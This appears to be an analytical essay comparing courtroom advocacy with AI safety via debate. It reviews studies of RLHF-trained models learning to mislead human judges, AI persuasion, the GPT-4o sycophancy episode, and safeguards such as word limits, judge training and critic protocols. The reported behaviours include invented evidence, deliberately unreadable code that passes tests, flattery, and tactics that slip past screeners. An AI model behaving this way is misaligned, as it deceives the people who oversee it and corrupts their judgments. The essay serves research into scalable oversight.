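The models' true accuracy hardly changed. After training with the first reward model, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes per story question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so the errors were not due to a lack of effort.

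Before training, the story model sometimes invented evidence that made no sense, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the evidence it invented was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. The programming model began to write tangled code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

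These results are direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit a stand-in for human judgment and then fool people in the same way. The automatic reward for programs had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The reward matched hurried human checking quite closely, including its weaknesses.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. They found that the code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the units in which a model reads text) to 482. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were given none of the story. The model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models could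 not recognize one, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing. In the programming run, the code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story runs with a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original run it had stayed near 50%. They then kept the newer model but restored the original flaws by cutting the stories short and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

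The original study's lead author told the critics, Chandna and colleagues, that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information. However, the critics corrected only one of the three runs and did not repeat the human evaluations.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But even people who had the story accepted many more wrong answers after training. The original and corrected runs suggest that training improves accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the reward can distinguish it from wrong answers, and that otherwise the model learns to sound right. On the questions debate is meant for, much therefore depends on whether an opponent can supply what the judge lacks.

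### Searching for what changes minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimized AI replies directly for persuasion. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked to AI models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers used 56,283 further conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

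This is best-of-n selection with human opinion as the target. For n = 12, the formula given earlier puts each reply about 1.6 nats from the starting model. With open-source models, selection moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points on average. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too alike for selection to matter much.

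The researchers also trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no measurable difference to the models' persuasiveness. Lawyers who copy celebrated closing speeches also learn only from successes. The reward model, by contrast, was trained to predict how much opinions would change, so it could rank a promising reply above a poor one.

The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. The most effective of eight prompts told the model to provide facts and evidence, and it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Selecting responses with the reward model also increased the number of claims. A court or debate judge would normally welcome more evidence, so a weakness for factual claims is harder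 to correct than a liking for jargon.

Tailoring the conversation to the listener added only about 0.4 points. If this result carries over from political opinions to verdicts, debaters may lose little by being unable to tailor a case to their judges as trial lawyers do.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had earlier trained adversaries against models of human choice. They studied simple decisions rather than arguments, but their method was broadly the same, with the search run against a model of people instead of people themselves.

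On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

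*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after good results in trials with users. Users began to complain after it reached the public. Their ratings may not have been the only cause of the model's sycophancy. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. Thumbs-up ratings also record whether people like an answer, whereas a debate judge has to decide which side is right.

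### AI systems against champion debaters

A proper comparison of lawyers and AI debaters would have both argue the same questions to the same people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came close, but used competitive debaters and professional canvassers instead of lawyers. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after exchanging messages with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes.

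All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had good reason to try hard, since they chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

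| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a kind of feedback that lawyers almost never get. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. Longer practice might have helped more, because eight hours is a short time to change habits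 formed over years of competition.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

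An advocate in court would be at less of a disadvantage, because the debaters produced only about 34 words a minute and a person can speak several times faster. The experiment is therefore better evidence about written argument than about trials. It also suggests that a word limit like Kenton and colleagues' might be useful with human judges too.

Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A debate judge would presumably have the same difficulty noticing false claims if no opposing debater corrected them.

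The AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. The models were general-purpose systems told to use the information-heavy strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, and nobody had trained them on these listeners. They therefore outperformed experts without the kind of training debate would involve. Such training might widen the gap, although selection produced only small gains on commercial models in 2025, which gives some reason to doubt that the gap would widen very much.

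These experiments measure persuasive strength but not error, because the policy statements had no right answers. Each persuader also worked alone. For the argument about courts, the results support the claim that machines can apply more pressure than skilled advocates, but they do not show how quickly a judge's error rate rises in response.

The advantage did extend from opinions to money. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser, even though the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for that charity. The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. Fading matters less in debate training because the judge votes immediately and the reward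 depends on that vote.

### Debates that helped people with strong beliefs

Of these experiments, only Liu and colleagues' gave the persuaders an opponent. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared how people judged with and without an opposing persuader. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether factual claims about the disease were true. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time.

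Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. For judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance, though their accuracy in debates rose as much as the mainstream judges' did.

When a lone consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up right only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but in only 8.6% of debates. Hearing the other side evidently protected some judges from a persuasive falsehood, even on a subject they already had strong opinions about.

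Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, though still not a good one. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard a lone consultant. Reporting 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

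The debaters in this study were following prompts, and nobody had trained them or selected their arguments for success with the judges, so the judges faced very little optimization pressure. Khan and colleagues' human judges also did well, under somewhat more pressure. Neither result rules out a decline like the one Kenton and colleagues saw when they trained a solver against an AI judge for much longer.

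### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had time to check claims for themselves. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

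People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Their own answers were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a person who agreed with it every time would have done as well without any research.

Participants' comments suggest one reason. People who found nothing that contradicted the AI took this as a sign it was correct, even if they barely understood the subject. The suggestions were often no help. For questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

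Nobody had optimized these wrong answers to mislead. If training did produce more convincing mistakes, they would probably also be harder to refute with a search engine. A judge who has learned to trust an AI system because it is usually right will be slow to notice if training makes it less accurate.

In principle, debate deals with this problem by having an opponent look for the contradicting evidence. Recchia and colleagues' results provide little evidence on whether this works, since they did not test debates in which the sides reply to each other. In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people answered similar questions with help from an older model. Those who also read a one-turn argument for each side were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

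Recchia and colleagues also question the usual comparison with consultancy. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time, like the one in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, is a weak baseline because a judge who trusts it will often be wrong. In practice, people would more often consult a system that gives its best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had done better than consulting a leading model that gives its best answer.

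### Debaters trained on human verdicts

None of these experiments used RL on human verdicts to train two debaters against each other and then had people judge the resulting debates. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with an AI judge that had learned from human verdicts, but did not test them on people. Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward derived from people's verdicts in debate research and tested it on people, but the model had no opponent. Liu and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues had both opponents and human judges, but prompted their models instead of training them.

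A direct test would need a feasible number of human judges. Researchers could train the debaters against a reward model that imitates people, save copies at several stages and ask people to judge debates from each. If the verdicts are independent, reliably detecting a 10-point fall in accuracy between two stages would take at most about 400 verdicts per stage, or 2,000 for five stages. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged 11 minutes, and at that length 2,000 verdicts would take about 370 hours. The test would need more verdicts if the same people judged many debates or the same questions kept recurring. It would show how human judges' error rate changes under increasing optimization pressure from matched debaters, which neither courtroom research nor experiments on AI judges can show.

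## What holds exploitation back in court and in training

A lawyer cannot simply use every argument that might sway a jury. The other side answers, court rules exclude some arguments, and the trial judge instructs the jurors on how to treat the rest. Developers can build versions of all three restraints into debate training. Each could reduce how much a judge's error rate rises with optimization pressure, but each also has drawbacks.

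### Answering the other side

The plaintiff's damages request is a good test of what an opponent can do, because it is a known tactic with a large effect. In a 2016 experiment, Campbell, Chao, Robertson and Yokum showed mock jurors a shortened medical malpractice trial. The plaintiff's lawyer asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for pain and suffering. Depending on the version, the defence lawyer ignored the figure, attacked it as outrageous, or said any award should be only $50,000. Each juror decided alone, and a computer grouped the decisions into simulated juries of twelve.

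The choice of reply made some difference when the plaintiff asked for $250,000, but no reply effectively countered the $5 million request. Asking for more slightly reduced the plaintiff's chance of winning, but the larger awards more than made up for it. In a hypothetical case, an even chance of winning $300,000 is worth $150,000 on average. If a larger request doubled the award but cut the chance of winning to 45%, the average would rise to $270,000. The $50,000 offer did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, although many defence lawyers avoid naming a figure because they fear it will sound like an admission of fault.

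Defence lawyers have read the experiment more hopefully. *Anchors Away*, a seminar handout by Magnus and Funderburg (2026), credits it with showing that a counter-offer cut awards by 43% compared with ignoring the request and by 76% compared with attacking it. The handout does not specify which request each figure comes from. If both come from the same one, attacking it led to awards more than twice as high as ignoring it did, perhaps because the attack kept the number in jurors' minds. The handout also lists an earlier study in which a counter-offer lowered awards and another in which it had no effect.

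Real jurors may be harder to anchor than simulated juries. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011) examined how deliberating jurors reacted to lawyers' figures in 31 cases that ended in an award. They describe the jurors as critical consumers of those figures. But a juror can call a lawyer's request absurd and still award more because of it. Ruling this out would require a second jury that heard the same case without the request.

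### When equal pressure cancels out

In a criminal case in Germany, both sides tell the judge what sentence they want. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, had 475 law students read a manslaughter case and choose a prison term. The order of the two demands made no difference, so this table combines both orders:

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence | Standard deviation of sentences |
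|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89 months | 18 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 103 months | 27 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 85 months | 30 months |

The demands in the top and bottom rows both average 90 months, and the average sentences are nearly the same because a more extreme defence demand offset a more extreme prosecution demand. But individual sentences were far more scattered when the demands were more extreme. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, so the two anchors cancelled out across the group but not within each student. A defendant's sentence would then depend more on who was judging. Some of this influence may have been reasonable, since the students could have treated the demands as expert advice.

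The same thing can happen in a debate where both sides exploit one judge bias. Suppose the evidence gives the correct side an advantage of m in the judge's eyes, and the judge's other reactions vary at random with standard deviation σ. A judge who picks whichever side seems stronger is right with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If both debaters adopt a tactic that adds exactly the same amount to each side's appeal, nothing changes. But if the tactic works better in some speeches than in others, and its effect on each side has standard deviation τ, accuracy falls to

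Φ( m / √(σ² + 2τ²) ).

With m and σ both equal to 1, this gives:

| Variation in the tactic's effect (τ) | Verdicts that are right | Information per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| 1 | 72% | 0.14 bits |
| 2 | 63% | 0.05 bits |

The information a verdict gives about which side is right ranges from zero bits for a coin toss to one bit for a verdict that is always right. In this example, neither debater gains from the tactic, but a developer would need about seven times as many verdicts to learn as much about the truth when τ is 2 as when τ is 0.

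Accuracy also falls if the tactic takes up space that a debater would have used for evidence. Halving m would reduce accuracy from 84% to 69%, even if the tactic's effect never varied. A tactic may also help the wrong side more, since a debater with good evidence has less need for a confident tone.

Competition removes a tactic only if there is a good reply to it. An opponent can answer a false claim by pointing to the line in the text that contradicts it. If the judge checks, the claim may lose more votes than it wins, and training will then make such claims rarer. Length and confidence are harder to answer. A debater can complain that the other side is padding its speech, but if the judge likes long speeches, matching the other side's length will usually win more votes. Training then pushes both sides towards length, as happened to Kenton and colleagues' critic before they imposed a word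 limit.

Anthropic's Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update describes early experiments in which versions of Claude 2 debated questions about stories. The judge's accuracy showed no strong trend as equally strong debaters improved, but it was much lower when one debater was stronger than the other. This fits the idea that error depends mainly on the gap in strength between the two sides. The debaters wrote only opening statements and never saw each other's arguments, so whatever protection the judge had did not come from rebuttals.

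An opponent also slows training. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable. Only half of each batch trained the solver. A judge may also do less checking itself when it can rely on a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate did not help in two of the five model pairings. In those two, the share of cases in which the judge checked the work fell by tens of percentage points when a critic was added.

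### Rules of evidence

American courts generally admit relevant evidence, and much of evidence law consists of exceptions. One of the broadest is Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers, including unfair prejudice, confusion and misleading the jury, substantially outweigh its value as proof.

Evidence can hurt one side without being unfair. A confession hurts the defendant more than almost any other evidence, and it is also some of the best proof there is. The treatise chapter *Rule 403 "Balancing"* interprets Rule 403 as applying only when the jury cannot evaluate the evidence rationally. A gruesome photograph of an injury that nobody disputes might qualify. According to the drafters' notes in the US Code (2013), the trial judge should also consider whether a jury instruction would probably work and whether the party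 could prove the same point another way. The judge has to predict how jurors will react, usually without any data.

Other rules are narrower. American courts forbid "golden rule" arguments, in which a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in a party's place. The reasoning is that people who imagine themselves as the victim stop being neutral. The D.C. Circuit's *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (2013) describes a lawyer who kept finding new ways to make such an argument. She represented five police officers who said that their employer had retaliated against them for complaining about discrimination. In her closing speech:

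1. She asked jurors whether they would hesitate to speak up if their boss would respond by calling a meeting of the whole office. The defence objected and the trial judge upheld the objection.
2. Almost immediately, she asked whether they wouldn't think twice about complaining. The trial judge upheld another objection.
3. She asked the jurors to put themselves "in the plaintiffs' shoes" when deciding on damages. This time the trial judge also told them to disregard the argument.
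4. She ended by saying that protecting these officers' right to complain would preserve everyone's rights.

The jury awarded four of the officers a total of $900,000. The city appealed, and the appeals court had to decide whether the improper remarks were harmless. Under its test, the remarks were harmless if the case was not close, if they concerned a side issue, or if the trial judge had taken effective steps to limit the damage. The court found that the case was close, the remarks concerned the central issues, and the trial judge's efforts had not been enough. It therefore reversed the judgment, five years after the officers sued and after a three-week trial.

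The D.C. Circuit said that the fourth remark, which was not a golden rule argument, might not have justified a reversal on its own. The scope of the ban was also unsettled. Every federal appeals court that had considered the question forbade golden rule arguments about damages, but at least four had allowed them about liability. The D.C. Circuit saw no good reason for the distinction.

Lawyers on both sides study the limits of the golden rule ban. An FDCC article (2017) explains how defence lawyers can use the ban, along with the wider ban on appeals to passion, against the Reptile strategy. That strategy asks jurors to protect their community, which comes close to a golden rule argument but doesn't ask them to imagine being the plaintiff. Advocate Magazine's *The Golden Rule*, written for plaintiffs' lawyers, calls the golden rule ban very limited and says trial lawyers need to know how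 to obey it while still reaching jurors' empathy.

In court, enforcement depends largely on the opposing lawyer. Most decisions hold, according to the State Bar of Michigan, that a party who does not object to a golden rule argument at trial loses the right to complain about it later. A new tactic that the rules would forbid may therefore escape review if the opposing lawyer does not recognize it in time.

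### Rules that target the wrong effect

Courts can also misjudge what a tactic does. Some American jurisdictions forbid "per diem" arguments, in which the lawyer suggests a value for each day of suffering and lets jurors multiply. At $200 a day, 30 years of pain comes to about $2.2 million. The usual fear is that the large total will anchor the award. *Time is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017) tested this with a video of a trial and 732 participants. A large lump-sum request raised awards, as in earlier research, but a per diem request of similar size did not. The per diem request did make participants more likely to find for the plaintiff, perhaps because it explained where the large figure came from. The researchers doubt that this effect justifies a ban.

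The post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* suggests that debate could benefit from the long experience behind rules of evidence. One reader doubted this because the people who wrote the rules could have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. The author replied that truth-seeking is the stated aim of evidence law and explains most of its exceptions, although some, such as lawyer-client confidentiality, protect other things. The per diem result supports the reader's doubt, since a rule that aims at the truth can still rest on a mistaken guess about jurors.

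AI developers are in a better position to test such guesses. They can train debaters with and without a proposed rule on questions with known answers, then compare the judge's accuracy. Courts can rarely make this kind of comparison, because no one holds the same trial under two sets of rules.

### Limits on debaters

Some rules in debate training restrict what debaters may write, and others restrict how far training may go. Anthropic's 2023 experiments used a simple rule of the first kind. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified ones. The rule did not limit how much debaters could quote. The researchers would have tightened it if debaters had started copying whole passages, but the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training.

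| Restraint | What it makes harder | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Winning by length | Short but aggressive attacks | Less room to explain a subtle error |
| Verified quotations | Inventing evidence | Real quotations taken out of context | Rejects harmless copying mistakes |
| KL penalty | Moving far from the starting model | Tactics the starting model already uses | Slows the learning of good habits too |
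| Weaker selection | Finding rare tactics that fool the judge | Tactics that any short search would find | The honest side finds fewer good arguments |

Courts have rough equivalents of the limits on length and invention, since trial judges can stop a lawyer from wasting time and lawyers may not make up evidence. Courts have nothing like the bottom two restraints, because no court tells a lawyer to prepare less thoroughly.

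Developers can use a KL penalty without knowing which tactics to look for, but it restrains good arguments as well as tricks. Suppose a useful habit, such as quoting the decisive passage, adds 20 points to a debater's win rate and a trick adds 10. If each starts in 1% of speeches, the formula for ideal training given earlier predicts that under a light penalty (β = 0.02) the trick grows to 60% of speeches and the habit to over 99%. A heavier penalty (β = 0.07) holds the trick to 4%, but the habit reaches only 15%.

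The same formula gives a rough idea of whether banning known tactics can stop a search that finds new ones. Suppose ten tricks each appear in 1% of speeches at the start, no two in the same speech, and each adds 10 percentage points to the win rate. At β = 0.02, ideally trained debaters would use one of the tricks in 94% of their speeches. Banning five would lower this to 89%. If nine were banned, debaters would still use the remaining trick in 62% of speeches. Something similar happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one winning trick and their model soon learned another.

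But the remaining tricks may be weaker than the ones developers find first. If the only trick left added 2 points instead of 10, it would appear in about 3% of speeches. So a list of bans can work well if it includes all the strong tricks. Developers would have to keep testing for new tricks, and on questions without an answer key they may not notice that one has become dominant.

A broad standard like Rule 403 covers tactics nobody has thought of yet, if someone recognizes them as misleading. In debate training, a separate AI model could screen speeches and remove anything likely to mislead the judge. Debaters would then win by finding misleading arguments that the screener lets through, so the screener would come under optimization pressure too. A trial judge who rules on evidence faces a milder version of this problem, because a lawyer can try only a few arguments in each trial.

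Developers can correct a mistake more easily than an appeals court can. If they discover that debaters have learned to evade a rule, they can return to an earlier version of the model, change the rule and train again, whereas the remedy in Caudle was a new trial.

### Instructing and training the judge

Telling judges to ignore a tactic is the easiest way to try to improve their judgment, but there is little reason to rely on it. Mock jurors often cannot disregard inadmissible evidence when told to, and the appeals court in Caudle did not think one instruction had undone four improper remarks. Giving a judge a task may work better than telling the judge to forget something. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped when the judge treated the critic's speech as a set of claims to verify, but not when the judge merely summarized it as testimony.

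A checklist could make this routine by having the judge find the step the critic calls wrong, rework it, and only then decide. The pre-deployment test that Elasky and colleagues propose also checks whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. But their debaters had not learned to beat a judge who works this way. Debaters trained against such a judge might write speeches that satisfy every item on the checklist while hiding the error somewhere the checklist does not cover. Checking also takes time, which matters when a person gives each verdict.

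Developers can go further and train the judge on debates whose right answers they know. Anthropic tried this in 2023, training the judge to name the right answer while training the debaters to win. It used 1,586 questions for training and kept 500 for testing. It also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it the debates.

| Training steps | Judge who read the debates | Blind judge |
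|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Because the blind judge did not improve, the other judge probably got better at evaluating debates rather than at guessing which answers tend to be right. The trained judge was also less affected, though still affected, when one debater was stronger than the other. In these experiments, training the judge raised its accuracy, even though stronger debaters alone did not. The results come from short runs with a model now well behind newer systems, and they cover only one kind of question.

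Anthropic's researchers thought a shortage of tasks and data was the biggest obstacle to further gains. They proposed training a judge on many tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters against it on a new kind of task to see whether the judge's skill carried over. Success would suggest that developers could train judges on easy questions and use them on hard ones. But training would push the debaters to find any tactics that the earlier tasks had not taught the judge to resist.

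Retraining the judge as the debaters change reduces this danger. In the image experiment, it removed most of the weakness that an opponent had guarded against. But retraining requires a steady supply of reliable verdicts on the debaters' newest arguments, and if those verdicts come from people, the judge may learn their mistakes along with their good judgment. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than updating the reward model during training or constraining the optimization, because a stronger model also provides a stronger critic. They did not compare the three methods in an experiment.

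Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues suggesting that a diverse panel may reduce the risk from systematic errors, but say that researchers have hardly tested such panels. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If a tactic lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. A panel therefore helps against tactics that fool a minority of judges but makes tactics that fool most of them more effective. It also multiplies the cost of every verdict.

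A judge could also refuse to decide. The plan behind Anthropic's experiments allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. Criminal courts have a similar default, since a jury with reasonable doubt must acquit. This leaves some questions unanswered, and a debater with a weak case may learn to try to confuse the judge if a draw is better than a loss.

### Letting the critic overrule people

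In a post for UK AISI, Hilton and Irving propose a protocol meant to make debate safe even though people will make some systematic errors. Asking several people, or asking again, can correct random mistakes, but it does not help when nearly everyone gets a question wrong, and perhaps nobody knows which questions those are.

Their protocol assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, such as 1%. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob tries to refute her, and the debate leads to smaller questions that people answer. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all the questions and replace the human answers to them with any he likes. This is a little like an American lawyer's right to remove a few potential jurors without giving a reason.

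With ideal play and unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds up no matter which small set of answers Bob rewrites. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob could correct all their wrong answers, and a false claim that depended on human error would fail.

Bob cannot write out his whole list because there are far too many possible questions. Hilton and Irving instead save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff determines whether to reject the human answer. Restoring Cliff to the same saved state each time keeps him from changing his policy to suit the latest argument. To check that he does not reject too many answers, the developers draw sample questions and count his rejections. This takes little effort, since only Cliff has to respond.

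The protocol has several unsolved problems. Cliff must foresee a great deal at the start, before the debate has shown which questions matter. Building his list during the debate might help, but different branches of an argument can depend on the same questions, and UK AISI's post offers no solution. The result about ideal play may also be weaker for real debaters, who can reject only sets of questions they can describe efficiently.

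Bob's power to overrule answers may also defeat true claims. Suppose the 1% applies to a million equally common questions, so Bob can overrule 10,000 answers. If Alice's sound argument that a bridge is safe depends on 40 human answers, he can overrule all of them. One reader of the post raised the same problem for the question of whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, because the facts about one program are a tiny part of the facts about all programs. If the 1% applied only to the 40 questions in this debate, Bob could overrule none of them, and a single human error could decide the outcome. The choice between natural and induced questions therefore affects both whether the protocol is safe and how many true claims it rejects.

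Developers would also have to choose ε. If they set it too low, people's errors will outnumber Bob's corrections, and if they set it too high, Alice won't be able to prove much. One suggestion in the discussion under the post was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would find roughly the highest ε that still allows useful work, but it wouldn't show whether that ε gives enough protection.
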